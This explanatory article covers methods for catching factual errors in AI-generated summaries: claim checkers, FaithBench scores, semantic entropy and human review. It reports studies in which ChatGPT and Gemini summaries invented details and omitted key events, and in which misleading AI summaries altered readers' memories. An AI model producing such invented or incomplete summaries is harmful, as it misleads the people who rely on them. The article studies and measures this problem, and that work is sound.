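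Each step can go wrong. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) use a model to list up to ten key claims per summary, with special attention to names, dates, numbers, events, places and organisations. The list should include both the hospital and the 21%. "The drug reduces pain" contains none of these, so the list could easily leave it out. If the search in the second step misses the right passage, the checker will flag a correct statement.

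### Checkers on hard cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on 750 summaries that ten models wrote from 75 short passages. It used passages for which popular checkers had disagreed about many of the summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the errors. The table gives the balanced accuracy of six checkers.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy |
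|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o, which splits the summary first | 62.3% |
| o1-mini, with a simple prompt | 61.2% |
| TruLens with GPT-4o, which splits the summary first | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o, with a simple prompt | 56.2% |
| Vectara's HHEM-2.1 | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt to reason first | 52.2% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Splitting the summary improved GPT-4o's results by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. GPT-4o and the other three OpenAI models tested did worse when told to reason before giving a verdict. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models hallucinated in their reasoning, which led to wrong verdicts.

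For most of the checkers, over 70% of the mistakes were clear, harmful hallucinations wrongly judged consistent with the source.

The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the summaries. If two checkers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so a test made of cases where checkers disagreed will lower their scores. GPT-4o was one of the five checkers used to choose the cases. The test also accepts "benign" hallucinations, which are additions that are true or reasonable but not supported by the source. A strict checker that flagged the drug's 2019 launch date would lose marks.

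Checkers score much higher on less selective tests. Si and colleagues compared them on 12 collections of statements and documents. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100, o3 82.1, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode 84.4. Scores varied widely between collections. For example, o3 scored 92.2 on one but 67.8 on summaries of CNN articles.

FaithLens is a checker with only eight billion parameters, but its developers report that it outperformed o3 and GPT-5.2. It explains each verdict so that a reader can find the error. In training, it was rewarded for explanations that led a weaker model to the right verdict. This should make its explanations clear, but in use a wrong verdict can also come with a clear explanation.

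### What a checker leaves behind

A hypothetical checker reviews 1,000 summaries, 100 of which contain an error. It catches 80% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, far above any result on FaithBench.

The checker flags 80 faulty summaries and 90 sound ones, so more than half of its 170 flags are false alarms. It passes the other 830 summaries, 20 of which are faulty. The error rate among the summaries readers receive falls from 10% to 2.4%.

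That is a large improvement, but the flags become less useful as the summariser gets better. If only 10 summaries in 1,000 were faulty, the same checker would catch eight and wrongly flag 99. More than 90% of its flags would be false alarms, and the people checking them would probably start to ignore them.

A second checker could help. The table assumes that it is as good as the first and that their mistakes are independent.

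| Rule | Faulty summaries caught | Sound summaries flagged | Faulty among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 80 | 90 | 20 of 830 (2.4%) |
| Two checkers, flag if either does | 96 | 171 | 4 of 733 (0.5%) |
| Two checkers, flag only if both do | 64 | 9 | 36 of 927 (3.9%) |

It is optimistic to assume that two checkers miss errors independently. If both overlook the same 20 errors, perhaps because both accept sentences like "The drug reduces pain", the second checker catches none of the errors the first one missed.

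Xie and Ni use models from different companies to try to make the models' mistakes less similar. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus lists the claims, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat judge them. The judges use evidence from the source document, Wikipedia and the open web, because any one search engine may have outdated or missing pages. If the evidence against a claim is strong enough, Qwen-Plus corrects it, changing as few words as possible. Xie and Ni tested this on SummEdits, a collection in which sound and faulty summaries differ by only small edits, and report that it made news summaries more factually consistent.

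Checking a summary against outside evidence tests its factuality as well as its faithfulness. If the source report contains a wrong figure and a web page gives the right one, the system might "correct" a summary that faithfully repeated the report's figure. A newspaper might want that correction, but someone who needs to know what the report says would not.

### Looking for disagreement between samples

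Another method, semantic entropy, looks for invention by asking the model the same thing repeatedly. To check the figure in a summary, a program might ask, "By how much did pain scores fall?" and have the model answer ten times from the report. It then groups answers with the same meaning, so "12%" and "12 per cent" count as one. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

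$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0. Seven answers of 12% and three of 21% give 0.88, and ten different answers give 3.32. A high value suggests that the model is making the answer up. The consistency check that reduced GPT-5's errors on SimpleQA is a simpler version that uses two answers.

The grouping matters because different wording isn't evidence of error. Two faithful summaries can also select different facts, so it makes more sense to compare answers about one detail than to compare whole summaries.

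Like the two-answer check, semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Wang and colleagues' system also uses several samples, but it compares each sentence with the source rather than treating repeated content as correct.

### People as the last check

Someone has to review the checker's 170 flags, and a person who reviews only those misses the 20 faulty summaries that it passed. Reviewing everything takes far longer, and people miss errors too. FaithBench's annotators sometimes agreed no better than chance when they worked independently, though their agreement improved greatly after they discussed their disagreements.

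Reviewers catch absurd errors most easily. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* describes an AI-written police report that said an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the sound of a Disney film playing in the background. Nobody is likely to believe that, but a mistake about a road sign is easier to believe.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (September 2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno examined both the errors in AI summaries and their effect on people who had seen the original event. They made two 25-second clips with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car turns right at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up. One clip has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

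ChatGPT and Gemini each summarised both clips five times, for a total of 20 summaries. According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, the prompt asked for everything important in at least 300 words. All 20 summaries contained errors, and 19 didn't mention the collision. On average, they left out 51.6% of the 19 details the researchers considered central.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
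|---|---|---|
| Summaries with invented elements | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Summaries with critical inaccuracies | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Central details omitted, on average | 52.1% | 51.1% |

ChatGPT invented reckless manoeuvres and extra vehicles, while Gemini tended to confuse the direction of the turn or the order of events. Three hundred words is a lot for 25 seconds of video, and that length may have encouraged some of the invention, but it doesn't explain why the summaries left out the collision.

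For the second part, the researchers recruited 331 people and analysed the results of 328. Each person watched a clip and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a 21-sentence summary by ChatGPT, one sentence at a time. Half read a version with the right road sign, and half read one in which the researchers had swapped the sign, for example from a yield sign to a stop sign. Everyone then had to say from memory which sign had been in the video.

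After the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% after the misleading one. On details that the summary didn't mention, such as the time of day, 96.6% of answers were right, so most people had paid attention to the video.

The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% of the AI group and 43.4% of the transcriber group chose the right sign, which isn't a significant difference. People who distrusted AI did no better than people who trusted it.

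TecnoAndroid overstates the result when it says that more than half of the sample ended up with a false memory. Only half of the sample read the misleading summary, and 55.2% of that group chose the wrong sign, compared with 16.4% of those who read the accurate summary. The difference is about 39 percentage points. Some people may also have relied on the text because they had forgotten the sign or never noticed it. The accurate summary would have helped them choose correctly, so the 83.6% accuracy among its readers isn't a measure of unaided memory.

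The study's design follows a 1978 experiment on how misleading information changes eyewitness memory, and Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* rightly says that the study doesn't reveal a new weakness in the brain. Any written account with the wrong sign might have had the same effect on memory.

### From a video clip to a document

The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) applies the findings to summaries of news articles, but the study tested only summaries of video. To report the collision, a model had to recognise it in the video, whereas a written accident report would put the words "the car hit a pedestrian" in the prompt. The 19 missing collisions are therefore very weak evidence of how often models omit the main point of a document.

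The memory experiment is more relevant because the participants read text, and a wrong figure in a summary could mislead someone in the same way as a wrong sign. But the participants had to rely on a day-old memory of the clip, like someone reading an AI summary of a meeting the day after attending it, with no recording. A reviewer with the trial report open can look up the 12% in a few seconds.

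Participants who knew that an AI had written the summary were misled just as often as those who didn't. That is awkward for rules that depend on human oversight. Clubic's *L'IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n'ont jamais existé* points out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act expects the people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware that they may trust a machine too readily. However, the experiment didn't let participants compare the summary with its source, so it didn't test whether checking would have helped.

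*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a real review. Its 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired people's memory of the incident and influenced their view of it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Having people actively look for errors in the report or watch the officer's body-camera footage largely prevented these effects. Both safeguards take time, and watching all the footage takes as long as it would without a summary.
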